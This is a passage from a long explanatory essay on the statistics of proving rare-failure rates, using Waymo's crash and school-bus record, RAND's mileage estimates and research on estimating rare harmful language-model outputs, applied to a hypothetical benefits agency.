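In 2013, 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to go without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher. The rule of three gives 275 million miles. They also calculated the miles needed to estimate the cars' death rate to within 20%, and to show that it was 20% lower than that of human drivers. The table gives their results for deaths, and for reported injuries and reported crashes, which are far more common.

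| What the miles must show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Injuries (77) | Crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than people's, if no failures occur | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% lower than people's, with 80% power | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The figure of 8.8 billion miles is the distance over which 96 deaths would be expected at the human rate. Chance makes a count vary by roughly its square root, so a count of 96 has a 95% range of about 20% either way. If driverless cars were 20% safer than people, a test of about 5 billion miles would have only an even chance of detecting the improvement, and an 80% chance would require 11 billion. Detecting a 5% improvement would require 215 billion.

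To turn miles into years, Kalra and Paddock imagined a fleet of 100 cars, larger than any company was known to have, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. The fleet would cover 22 million miles a year, so it would need 12.5 years to drive the 275 million miles and about 500 years to drive the 11 billion. They concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before putting the cars on sale.

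These figures are optimistic because they treat the human rate as exactly known. One year's deaths give only an estimate of it, many injuries and crashes go unreported, and the rate changes over time. The death rate was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994, so a car with a rate of 1.4 would have been safer than human drivers in 1994 but not in 2013. Kalra and Paddock also used the national average for all vehicles, because they were considering a car that could drive anywhere. Waymo's cars drive only in certain cities, so a fair comparison requires local rates.

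### What Waymo's cars have done

Waymo's driverless mileage has grown quickly. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025) covers the period to September 2025, and by March 2026 the total was 220.6 million. Over that distance, Waymo reported 94% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had in the same places, or about 3 instead of 50. Its latest release, with data to June 2026, covers 271.3 million miles in five metropolitan areas. The counts below are calculated from the differences and percentages that Waymo published.

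| Crashes involving | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| An airbag deploying in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

The difference between three crashes and 58 is far too large to be chance. The 95% range for a count of three is 0.6 to 8.8, so if the figure of 58 is right, the true reduction is between 85% and 99%.

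The reported reduction in serious crashes has risen with each release, but this doesn't show that the software has improved. Waymo (2026) reported a 92% reduction across just over 170 million miles, which also works out at about three crashes. The percentage then rose because the cars drove another 100 million miles without adding to that count. If the underlying crash rate had not changed, this would happen about one time in six. The count could still rise, because Waymo classifies these crashes from police reports and marks a case as unknown until it has the report.

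RAND overestimated how many years the testing would take because the fleet grew larger than it had assumed. In the spring of 2026, Waymo's cars drove about 51 million miles in three months, more than RAND's assumed fleet would have driven in two years. Even at that pace, driving the 11 billion miles needed to show a 20% reduction in deaths would take more than 50 years.

### Why a large difference shows sooner

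Waymo could show a reduction in serious crashes with a small fraction of 11 billion miles for two reasons. Crashes with a serious injury or death are roughly 20 times as common as deaths, so they accumulate faster. The reduction was also 95%, compared with the 20% assumed in the 11-billion-mile estimate, and a larger difference takes fewer miles to detect.

The size of the difference matters more. A 20% improvement means that where people would have 100 crashes, the cars have 80, and chance alone often moves a count of 100 by ten or more. By RAND's formula, testers have to wait until people would have had about 124 failures. If the cars have 94% fewer failures than people, testers can use the rule of three and wait only until people would have had three. There is an 83% chance that the cars will have had none by then, as the rule requires.

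For deaths, this cuts the required distance from 11 billion miles to 275 million, the same as in RAND's failure-free test. A car with half the human death rate would need about 1.8 billion miles. For serious crashes, about 13 million miles would be enough to show a 94% reduction. Showing a 20% reduction would take more than 500 million, so Waymo still could not have shown it reliably.

### What the record says about deaths

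Waymo does not report deaths separately, because it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. Metzger (2026), in *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault*, counted three fatal collisions involving a Waymo by 28 August 2026 and reported that the Waymo was not at fault in any of them.

In San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding vehicle hit a line of cars at a traffic light and killed a passenger in one of them. An empty Waymo was among the six vehicles hit, Shaban reported for a local television station. In Dallas in August 2026, a car hit a man and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

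The Dallas collision came after the end of June, so at most two of the three fell within the 271.3 million miles. The national rate would produce about three deaths over that distance. A fleet as dangerous as the average American driver would have two or fewer 43% of the time, so the record so far provides almost no evidence on whether Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths. The upper bound after two failures is 2.3 per 100 million miles, twice the national rate.

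A fair comparison includes collisions that were not the Waymo's fault, because the human rate also includes the deaths of people whose drivers did nothing wrong. Without those collisions, the count would be zero and the upper bound 1.1 per 100 million miles, almost exactly the human rate.

The national rate is also not directly comparable with Metzger's count, because it counts deaths, while Metzger counted collisions that involved a Waymo. If people had been driving every car in the San Francisco crash, at least six human drivers would have been involved in a fatal collision that caused one death. People are therefore involved in fatal collisions more often than 1.09 times per 100 million miles, and a fair benchmark would be easier for Waymo to beat. The national rate also includes motorways and country roads, where the risks are different.

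The fleet has had three fatal collisions. If the national rate is used as the benchmark anyway, the fleet would have to reach about 710 million miles without a fourth for the upper bound on its rate to fall below 1.09 per 100 million miles. At its spring 2026 pace, it would reach that mileage in the second half of 2028.

### How fair the comparison is

Waymo did this analysis itself, but much of the data is public. Companies must report crashes of driverless cars to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency. Waymo publishes the list of reports it used, so anyone can repeat the calculation. A change to the federal reporting rules took effect in June 2025 (Waymo, 2025). This mainly affects minor scrapes, since companies must still report every crash with an injury or an airbag deployment.

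The human benchmark comes from police records in the same counties, weighted towards the areas where Waymo's cars drive most. The weighting matters because the expected rate of serious crashes is 0.39 per million miles in San Francisco but 0.10 in Phoenix. The benchmark doesn't adjust for some other differences, such as time of day, because nobody publishes how far people drive at each hour. Even with Phoenix's rate, the lowest of the five, applied to every city, human drivers would be expected to have about 27 serious crashes over the same distance, compared with Waymo's three. The benchmark would have to be more than seven times too high for chance to plausibly explain the difference between it and Waymo's record.

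Under-reporting has a larger effect on the figures for minor injuries. NHTSA estimates that people don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police, and Waymo raises the human crash rate to allow for this. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such adjustment for serious crashes, so if some of those also go unreported, its comparison understates the advantage of the driverless cars.

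The benchmark also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. That is fair for judging the effect on road safety today, but it doesn't show that the cars are better than a sober, attentive driver. Waymo would like to make that comparison but lacks data on how many miles sober drivers drive. The age of the cars explains very little of the difference. In a study with the reinsurance company Swiss Re, over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than people driving recent models.

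The comparison leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven few miles, and counts only crashes in which something touched Waymo's car. The second rule is reasonable because police records don't list a human driver whose car nobody touched, but it can exclude a crash that a driverless car helped to cause.

Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a likely case from October 2025. A routing error sent a Waymo that was not ready for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in the right-hand lane. Four vehicles got round it. The next, an SUV, hit a pickup truck in the neighbouring lane, and the truck went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain. Waymo reported the crash to the federal agency, but the account mentions no contact with the Waymo. If there was none, the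 comparison would exclude the crash on both grounds.

The totals also combine every version of the software because, Waymo says, splitting the miles would leave too few for each version. More than half of the 271.3 million miles were driven after September 2025, so the totals mostly reflect recent software, but they can't be used to judge the current version on its own. A version that drove for one month would cover about 17 million miles. Even if it had no serious crashes, the upper bound on its serious-crash rate would be about 0.18 per million miles, only slightly below the human rate of 0.21. A dangerous update could therefore do harm for some weeks before it changed the totals much.

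### Independent checks

The most thorough outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, whose *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) summarises a study of crash reports from 2021 to 2024. The researchers removed hundreds of duplicates and incidents that were not real crashes. For each of the remaining 736, they judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, and they kept the 22% that met this test. For example, they kept a crash in which an airbag deployed but left out one in which somebody complained of pain and then drove off.

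Of the crashes that remained, 64 involved a Waymo with no driver. These cars had driven about 50 million miles. Human drivers would have had roughly 200 such crashes over that distance, so the reduction was 68%. For injury crashes it was 81%, close to Waymo's own figure.

The rate of all police-reportable crashes was lower for Waymo's cars than for human drivers by 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, though the cars had driven few miles there. Waymo reports a 90% reduction in San Francisco, but that figure covers only injury crashes, over a later and longer period, so both figures may be right. The cars may avoid most of the crashes that hurt people there while still having many minor ones.

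The IIHS researchers made their own judgments about each crash, but they took the crash reports and the mileage from Waymo. A crash that Waymo failed to report would be missing from both analyses. The researchers could not calculate a crash rate for other companies, because those companies don't publish their driverless mileage. IIHS considers the federal system too weak to monitor a large expansion. Quartz reports that critics have asked for more independent evaluations for similar reasons, and that analysts have pointed to the small number of severe crashes.

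Understanding AI read the reports of 78 Waymo crashes serious enough to cause an injury or set off an airbag. They happened between August 2025 and March 2026, when the cars probably drove more than 100 million miles. In 48 of the crashes, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in 24 of those the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or traffic light. Another 12 were collisions with a stopped Waymo from other directions. When the Waymo made a mistake, it was nearly always too cautious, for example by stopping where other drivers didn't expect it to.

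This fits Waymo's breakdown of injury crashes. Its cars had 15 at junctions, while human drivers would have had 404. The improvement was much smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 instead of 169. The reports come from Waymo, which has an interest in how they describe the other driver, though a rear-end collision at a red light leaves little room for interpretation.

### The school buses

American drivers must stop when a school bus stops and extends its stop arms, because children may be crossing. In September 2025, an Atlanta television station broadcast a video of a Waymo driving past a stopped school bus. NHTSA opened an investigation a month later. The Austin school district listed 19 such cases since the start of the school year in a letter to the agency, and asked Waymo to stop driving while school buses were running. In December, Waymo announced a voluntary recall, which for a driverless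 car can mean a software update. The Robot Report gives this sequence of events.

Waymo cars continued to pass stopped school buses after the recall. According to the NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents, a Waymo in Austin came upon a stopped school bus on 12 January 2026 and sent a prompt to a remote worker in Michigan. The worker wrongly replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed it too. The district reported another case two days later, involving a bus on a route for children with special needs. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* dates the board's inquiry to 23 January.

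Waymo's safety figures would not have revealed these violations, because they are based on crashes, and a car that illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone adds only miles. Yet the violations were not especially rare. By March 2026, Waymo's cars had been in about 11 injury crashes in Austin since they started driving there, but they had illegally passed the district's school buses at least 19 times within a few months. They had driven less than 16 million miles in the city, so there was more than one violation per million miles.

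Waymo could have found a failure this common with a fairly small test, provided that the test counted it and ran while schools were in session. The 19 cases aren't enough to calculate how likely a Waymo was to pass a given bus, because they don't include the number of buses for which the cars stopped correctly. A proper test would measure exposure in encounters with stopped school buses rather than in miles.

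For the benefits agency, the equivalent would be a machine that sends every refusal without the paragraph on how to appeal. If the agency counted only wrong refusals, it might record zero errors.

### Miles driven after release

Most of these miles came from live service, not from a parallel test. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. By the end of 2024 its cars had driven about 50 million miles without a driver, according to IIHS, so at launch it had far fewer than the 275 million miles in RAND's calculation. It relied on what it calls a safety case, a structured argument with evidence from several kinds of tests, including simulated driving. The miles could confirm that argument only after the launch, and passengers and other road users bore the risk that it was wrong.

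Kalra and Paddock argued that developers could not gather enough miles before releasing the cars. They suggested pilot projects as an intermediate step, with rules that change as the evidence comes in. Waymo's record is consistent with their argument because the company gathered its miles through a commercial passenger service.

In a parallel test, a person would be driving, so the test would miss the most common kind of serious Waymo crash, in which another driver runs into the back of a car driven by the software. Live service records those crashes but has no discordant cases to count, so Waymo has to compare its cars with the average driver in the area.

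An agency could expect an equally quick result only if its machine outperformed its caseworkers by an equally wide margin. Suppose the agency knows that its caseworkers cause one grave failure in 100,000 decisions. If the machine causes 94% fewer, a test of 300,000 decisions, or 7.2 months, has an 83% chance of showing that the machine is better. If the machine causes 20% fewer, the test would need about 12.4 million decisions, or 25 years, by RAND's formula.

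## Ways to learn about rare failures from a shorter test

An agency that can't test for 25 years can try to learn more from each case it tests. It can supply rare cases on purpose, sample dangerous cases more often than they occur, extrapolate from near misses, or count evidence from before the test. Each method can shorten a test considerably, but depends on an assumption about cases the agency hasn't tested.

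### Supplying rare cases on purpose

Suppose one application in 1,000 comes from someone who has just left prison. In a parallel test, the agency would need 7.2 months to collect 300 of these applications. It could instead take 300 from its archive and run them through the machine in a day, although reviewers would still have to work out the right answers. If the machine causes no grave failures in those 300, the upper bound on its grave failure rate for these applicants is 1%. Because these applicants send 0.1% of all applications, they can add at most one grave failure per 100,000 decisions to the overall rate.

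For a condition that affects a share *s* of cases, the number of clean tests needed to keep its contribution below a limit *L* is about

*m* = 3*s*/*L*

This is a thousandth of 300,000, but only because the test ignores the other 99.9% of applications. Testing ten conditions of the same size would take 3,000 tests and cover 1% of applications. Covering every application would still take 300,000. So supplying rare cases shortens the test only if the agency has other reasons to trust the machine with the cases the test leaves out.

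The method is most useful for situations that occur only at certain times. In the ten-year flood example, suppose the 1,000 wrongly refused households were among 5,000 that applied without proof of address. Staff could take 30 ordinary files, remove the proof of address and submit them. There is a 99.9% chance that the machine would wrongly refuse at least one, and the agency would not need a 30-year trial.

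Driverless cars go through similar tests. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) describes scenario-based testing, which evaluates a car in representative and dangerous traffic situations rather than only on total mileage.

But someone has to think of the flood and guess what the applications would look like. If 200 real households gave the address of the same emergency shelter, the machine might treat the shared address as a sign of fraud. The 30 edited files would not reveal this. Edited files can also make a test look larger than it is, since 300 variants of ten files may provide little more evidence than ten independent cases.

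Old cases must be chosen well, even when a test uses many of them. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes how developers can replay past conversations with a new language model before releasing it. The replay can find only failures that occur in the conversations it uses. A catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing among 1 million. Outside auditors are at a disadvantage because the best predictions came from private records of how people use the model. Predictions from WildChat, a public collection of conversations, were informative but much weaker.

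### Drawing dangerous cases more often

If the agency simply added dangerous cases to its sample, the sample's failure rate would be too high. Importance sampling corrects for this by giving each case a weight, which is its probability in real life divided by its probability in the sample. The estimate of the failure rate from *m* cases is

*p̂* = (1/*m*) × Σ *f*<sub>i</sub>*w*<sub>i</sub>

where *f*<sub>i</sub> is 1 if case *i* is a failure and 0 otherwise, and *w*<sub>i</sub> is its weight. For example, the agency might suspect that the machine fails mostly on applications with missing wage records. These are 1% of real applications, but the agency makes them half of a sample of 10,000.

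| | Missing wage records | Complete wage records |
|---|---|---|
| Share of real applications | 1% | 99% |
| Share of the sample | 50% | 50% |
| Weight | 0.02 | 1.98 |
| Cases tested | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Grave failures found | 4 | 0 |

The estimate is 4 × 0.02 / 10,000, which is 0.8 in 100,000, or four grave failures a year. If that is right, an ordinary sample of 10,000 applications would have had a 92% chance of containing no grave failures.

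However, a single grave failure among the complete files would have raised the estimate to about 21 in 100,000, because each complete file in the sample has a weight of 1.98. Finding none in 5,000 only shows that complete files contribute at most 59 in 100,000. To lower that limit to one in 100,000, the agency would again need about 300,000 clean cases. The estimate of four a year is therefore reliable only if the agency is right about where the failures are. Cases with no chance of entering the sample are a bigger problem, because their failures can never affect the estimate.

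The weights also have to be right. If wage records are missing from 2% of real applications instead of 1%, the estimate doubles.

Feng and colleagues applied importance sampling to driverless cars in a 2023 paper in *Nature*. They trained simulated cars around the test vehicle to make dangerous manoeuvres more often than real drivers do, and weighted the results to correct for the difference. Their training method, dense reinforcement learning, skips the long uneventful stretches of driving that contain almost no information about crashes.

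Such tests need an accurate model of how people drive. If real drivers cut in dangerously ten times as often as the model assumes, the test will underestimate the rate of the resulting crashes by a factor of ten. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) lists validated simulation models among the typical requirements of accelerated tests.

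### Rare outputs of language models

Testers can avoid one of these difficulties, guessing the weights, when the system is a language model. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next piece of text at random, with probabilities that it computes. Testers with access to those probabilities can calculate exactly how likely any answer was.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, used importance sampling to estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer to a particular question. They made an unsafe version of the model by shifting its internal activations towards those it has when answering harmfully. They then drew answers from the unsafe version and had another model judge which were harmful. They weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe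 one.

On 313 harmful questions, the method's estimates from 1,000 answers mostly matched those from 10,000 ordinary answers. The paper reports that the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples overall and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers. At that rate, 500 ordinary answers would have only about a 5% chance of including even one harmful answer.

Small probabilities matter because people ask the same things many times. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the questions harmfully when asked each one once, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when asked each one 10,000 times. Harmless-looking changes in wording could also shift the probability by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one wording may not apply to another.

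Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) tested this method against their own in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* and found a much smaller benefit. In one experiment, a small model continued the beginning of a children's story, and a toxic continuation counted as a failure. They first generated 1,048,576 ordinary stories to establish the true failure rate, 1.24 in 100,000. They then allowed each method 14,336 stories and repeated the experiment 40 times.

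The estimates from Angell's method had a standard deviation of 3.7 in 100,000. By the usual formula, ordinary sampling with the same number of stories would have had a standard deviation of about 2.9 in 100,000, so Angell's more elaborate method was less precise. The comparison used a single prompt on a small model, and Liu and colleagues ran Angell's method themselves as a rival to their own. Still, the result suggests that the 10- to 20-fold saving does not carry over to every model and failure.

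Their own method generates many stories at once and pauses at intervals to check which look likely to turn toxic. It copies some of those, dividing each story's weight among its copies, and drops some of the ordinary ones. The best version did about as well as ordinary sampling with twice as many stories, a modest gain for an agency that needs to shorten a six-year test.

Checking such estimates is difficult too. The rate of 1.24 in 100,000 comes from only 13 toxic stories in about a million. The 95% range for a count of 13 is about 7 to 22, so the true rate could be anywhere between 0.7 and 2.1 in 100,000. The average estimates of nearly all the methods fall inside this range, so their distance from 1.24 is weak evidence of which method is best.

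In a separate experiment, Liu and colleagues tested the effect of changing the definition of a failure after the stories had been generated. They used a different story opening, which led to a toxic story 4.4 times in 100,000, then lowered the toxicity threshold and reused the same stories. The true rate rose to 29 in 100,000, a figure based on about 300 stories. Angell's method gave only 12 in 100,000, because its unsafe version was built for the old definition. The best versions of Liu's method were within about 2% of the true rate, because they used only stories from the original model. An agency should therefore settle its definition of a grave failure before it draws an enriched sample.

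*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compares methods for estimating the rates of even rarer outputs, between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, on small models. Importance sampling methods that searched for triggering inputs often found none and returned an estimate of zero. This is dangerous because the estimate would also be zero for a safe model. A method that recombined parts of the models' internal activations avoided zeros but tended to overestimate the rate.

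The researchers' own method breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones, much as a one-in-100,000 event can be treated as five one-in-ten events that all happen in succession. This method was often more accurate when the researchers penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally. The method that overestimated did better when they penalised underestimates heavily, so an agency looking for catastrophic failures might reasonably prefer that one.

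A program needs examples of failures to learn which outputs are dangerous, but a failure with probability μ appears only about once in 1/μ ordinary attempts. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that training such a program is therefore itself a difficult rare-event problem.

### Extrapolating from near misses

A parallel test usually records whether a decision failed, but not how close it came to failing. Near misses are more common than failures, so a short test may contain enough of them to show a trend. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest and smallest values in a data set, provides ways to extend that trend to failures nobody has seen yet.

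Road safety researchers often measure near misses by time to collision, the number of seconds until two vehicles would hit each other if neither changed course. Suppose a driverless car comes within 1.5 seconds of a collision 100 times during a test, within one second ten times and within half a second once. Each half-second closer to a collision is ten times rarer. If this pattern holds down to zero, the car should crash about once in every ten tests of that length.

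*Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) uses a more flexible curve, the generalised Pareto distribution. Under this curve, the chance that a near miss beyond a chosen threshold goes further by at least *y* is

(1 + *ξy*/*σ*)<sup>−1/*ξ*</sup>

Here *σ* sets the scale and *ξ* sets how quickly the tail thins out. In the example, *σ* is 0.22 seconds and *ξ* is 0, so the formula becomes a simple exponential. With the same *σ*, a *ξ* of 0.1 would raise the expected number of crashes from 0.1 to 0.5, and a *ξ* of −0.1 would lower it to less than 0.001. With 100 near misses, the standard error of *ξ* is about 0.1, so the test could not reliably distinguish these three cases.

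The method also assumes that crashes develop from near misses. *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) describes the implicit assumption as the process being smooth enough to extrapolate to levels nobody has observed. A car that brakes a little late will have many near misses before it crashes, but one that can't see a white lorry against a bright sky may crash without having had any.

Such forecasts are hard to check on a system that rarely crashes. *Real-time risk estimation for active road safety* (2024) applied an extreme value model to sensor data from Waymo's cars, but had no definitive record of crashes in the study area to check the model against. The researchers instead tested how well the model predicted extreme near misses. Its estimates were generally higher than the observed numbers, some of which fell outside the model's confidence intervals. This is a reasonable test of the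 model, but it doesn't directly show how well the model predicts crashes.

### Forecasting a language model's worst answers

A correct decision can also be a near miss. Suppose the agency's machine is a language model whose answers vary slightly each time it runs. It might decide an application correctly in the trial but wrongly refuse it in one of 100 repetitions. By running each application many times, the agency could estimate the probability of failure for every case, even if the trial contained no failures.

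In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used such probabilities to forecast how a model would behave when far more people used it. They generated 100,000 questions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, then measured how likely several versions of the language model Claude were to answer each question with harmful information.

The method takes the ten highest probabilities in a small sample and fits a straight line to them on a suitable scale. Suppose the worst of 100 questions typically has a one in 10<sup>4</sup> chance of getting a harmful answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a one in 10<sup>3</sup> chance. The exponent has fallen by a quarter, from 4 to 3, and the method assumes that it falls by the same proportion each time the number of questions grows tenfold. The next exponent is 2.25, so the worst of 10,000 questions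 should have a chance of about one in 180, and the worst of 100,000 about one in 50.

Jones and colleagues used results from 100 to 1,000 questions to forecast results on 10,000 to 90,000, then checked the forecasts against what happened. The forecast of the worst question's probability was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time. When they used 900 questions to forecast 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten.

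But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% must have been wrong by an average factor of at least 3,000. Many of the probabilities were so small that even such errors made little practical difference. The method was better at forecasting how many questions would exceed a given risk, where it was typically off by a factor of about six or seven.

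Most of these results concern the probability of one particular sentence or keyword, which is quick to compute. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled actual answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether they contained the keyword. The average error was only a factor of 1.5. None of the experiments covered a deployment more than about 1,000 times larger than the test, and the test and deployment questions always came from the same source.

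Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the forecast on real user prompts that WildChat had marked as toxic, measuring the probability that the model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, they used 250 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 2,050, and the result was about 60 times too low.

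They give two explanations for this. The trend may be curved rather than straight, which can make the forecast too high or too low. Or the larger set may contain a rare, dangerous kind of prompt that the small sample lacks, which makes the forecast too low. If one application in 5,000 is of that kind, a sample of 1,000 will miss it 82% of the time, and the trend among the other applications won't reveal it.

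This may be why Jones and colleagues overestimated more often than they underestimated. Their questions were probably more alike than real users' prompts, because a program generated them all from the same instructions. An agency's applications are more like real users' prompts, so a reassuring forecast would deserve less trust than the original results suggest.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its failures follow the line more closely. This reduced the squared error of the forecast by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings they built. They prefer forecasting to importance sampling partly because importance sampling deliberately causes many failures, which could be dangerous if the failures are severe. This danger matters for a system that can send payments or change files, but little for a benefits machine whose decisions have no effect during the test.

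### Counting evidence from before the test

The agency usually has some evidence about the machine before the test starts. The supplier has tested it, engineers have reviewed its design, and other agencies may already use it. Bayes' rule can combine this evidence with the trial results, but it requires a complete prior. If the trial records no failures, the details of that prior largely determine the answer, as they did for the contrast agent.

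Bishop, Littlewood, Strigini, Zhao and colleagues developed conservative Bayesian inference to avoid this. The assessor states only a belief they can defend, such as 90% confidence that the machine meets its design goal. They then use a theorem to find the prior that is least favourable to the machine among all those consistent with that belief, and base the assessment on it.

Write θ for the assessor's confidence before the test and ε for the failure rate that the designers aimed at. After *n* clean decisions, the lowest confidence that the failure rate is below a limit *L* is

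θ(1 − ε)<sup>*n*</sup> / [θ(1 − ε)<sup>*n*</sup> + (1 − θ)(1 − *L*)<sup>*n*</sup>]

The least favourable prior assumes that a machine that meets the goal only just meets it, and that one that misses it is only just above the limit. Such machines are the hardest to tell apart. Setting the confidence to 95% and solving for *n* gives

*n* ≈ ln(19(1 − θ)/θ) / (*L* − ε)

For the agency, *L* is one in 100,000. Suppose the designers aimed at one in 10 million, which is 100 times stricter.

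| Confidence before the test that the machine meets the design goal | Clean decisions needed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 75,000 | 1.8 months |
| 80% | 157,000 | 3.8 months |
| 50% | 297,000 | 7.1 months |
| 10% | 519,000 | 12.5 months |

An assessor who starts with 90% confidence can finish in a quarter of the usual time, while one who starts with 10% confidence needs longer than the rule of three requires. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* shows the same pattern for driverless cars. The test takes 69 million miles if the prior belief is strong. If it is weak, the test takes 476 million miles, which is more than RAND's 275 million.

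In the first row, the assessor is already 90% confident before the test, and the 75,000 decisions raise that only to 95%. An assessor who started at 95% would need no test to reach that level. If the assessor should have started at 50%, the same clean test would justify only 68% confidence.

After one grave failure, the theorem can require a longer test than the ordinary method does. Suppose the assessor also accepts that no such machine could fail less often than once in a billion decisions. With 90% initial confidence and one failure, the theorem requires about a million decisions, or two years, compared with 474,000 for an ordinary test that allows one failure. The requirement is higher because, under the least favourable prior after a failure, a machine that meets its goal would almost never fail, so the failure counts heavily against it.

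### Where the prior comes from

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* suggests basing the 90% on the fraction of similar earlier systems, developed and checked in a similar way, that turned out to be as good as intended. But somebody must have measured those systems, and showing that just one of them failed less than once in 10 million decisions would take 60 years at the agency's volume. The evidence for a strong prior may therefore require far more decisions than the test it is supposed to shorten.

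It is also unclear which systems count as similar. Strigini and Wright (2014), in *Bounds on survival probability given mean probability of failure per demand*, note that software assessors often rely on the developers having followed recognised standards, and usually don't say how much confidence this justifies. Strigini and Wright also list complex systems that failed on first use despite rigorous assessment, including the Ariane V rocket. Any prior for such a system should therefore allow some probability of a very high failure rate.

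Supporters of the method reply that the alternatives also contain assumptions. The uniform and Jeffreys priors each specify a full probability distribution that hardly anyone would defend in detail, whereas the 90% is a single number that people can debate. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* proposes basing that number on simple safety mechanisms that don't use machine learning, such as one that stops a car, because engineers can check these by established methods. A benefits agency could similarly use a fixed rule that blocks refusals for households with no recorded income.

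That seems a better basis than the supplier's confidence in the machine itself, since nobody can yet prove that a learned program's design is correct. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) accepts that a relatively strong prior could reduce the testing needed to a feasible amount, but it requires all the testing to be done on the same version of the software.

Strigini and Wright offer a method that needs less prior information. An assessor may be able to defend an average failure rate, but not how the possible rates are spread around it. Treating that average as the true rate always gives a cautious prediction of the chance of no failures. For example, a machine known to fail once in a million decisions has a 61% chance of a year without a grave failure. If a machine instead has a 90% chance of never failing and a 10% chance of failing once in 100,000 decisions, its average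 failure rate is the same, but its chance of a year without a grave failure is 90%.

A calculation can be cautious in one part and still give an overly optimistic result. Salako and Muhammad studied a car's safety monitor, which can either miss a danger or raise a false alarm. If the log records that the monitor failed but not how, the conclusion can be dangerously optimistic even when the assessor tries to use the log conservatively. Another user's record of "four errors" would therefore be much less useful to the agency than a record of how many were wrong refusals.

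*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that more failure-free tests can eventually reduce confidence if the assessor doubts that the tests are independent. A reliable machine would produce a very long run without failures, but so would a machine whose results each tended to repeat the one before.

### What a short test can check

Each method replaces months or years of testing with an assumption, and the agency can check only part of that assumption during a short test.

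| Method | What the agency assumes | What a short test can check |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying rare cases | The machine is safe on the cases left out, and the supplied cases are realistic | Whether the supplied cases resemble the few real ones that arrive |
| Importance sampling | Failures occur mainly where the agency looks, and it knows how common those cases are | How common those cases are |
| Extrapolation | The worst cases follow the trend of the milder ones | Whether the trend holds up to the size of the test |
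| Prior evidence | The initial confidence is justified | Whether the machine fails often enough to contradict it |

The agency could check an extrapolation by using the first 25,000 applications to forecast the worst cases in all 250,000. An accurate forecast would support a tenfold extrapolation. It would be weaker evidence for extrapolating from 250,000 to 2.5 million, because the larger set may include a kind of application that did not appear among the 250,000.

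The agency can use all four methods, but it can't simply multiply their savings, because one oversight can make all of them miss the same failure. If nobody thinks of 200 households sharing a shelter's address, staff won't write that test case, and the sample won't include it. There may be no near misses, because the machine handles ordinary addresses without difficulty. The supplier's engineers, whose tests supported the 90% confidence, probably didn't think of it either.

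## How well people handle the rare cases

The main argument for keeping people in charge of rare situations is that they may recognise a decisive fact missing from the machine's data, even if nobody thought of it before the test. For example, a caseworker who opened the tenth application from the same emergency shelter during a flood would probably know at once why the addresses matched.

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example in 1954. Suppose a formula predicts very accurately whether a professor will go to the cinema on a given evening. Anyone who knows he has just broken his leg can predict better than the formula, which doesn't account for broken legs because they are too rare to appear in the data used to build it.

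In *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), Dawes, Faust and Meehl accepted that a rare fact, such as a broken leg, can justify overruling a formula, but they argued that people see such exceptions too often. When people are free to overrule a formula, they make more wrong corrections than right ones.

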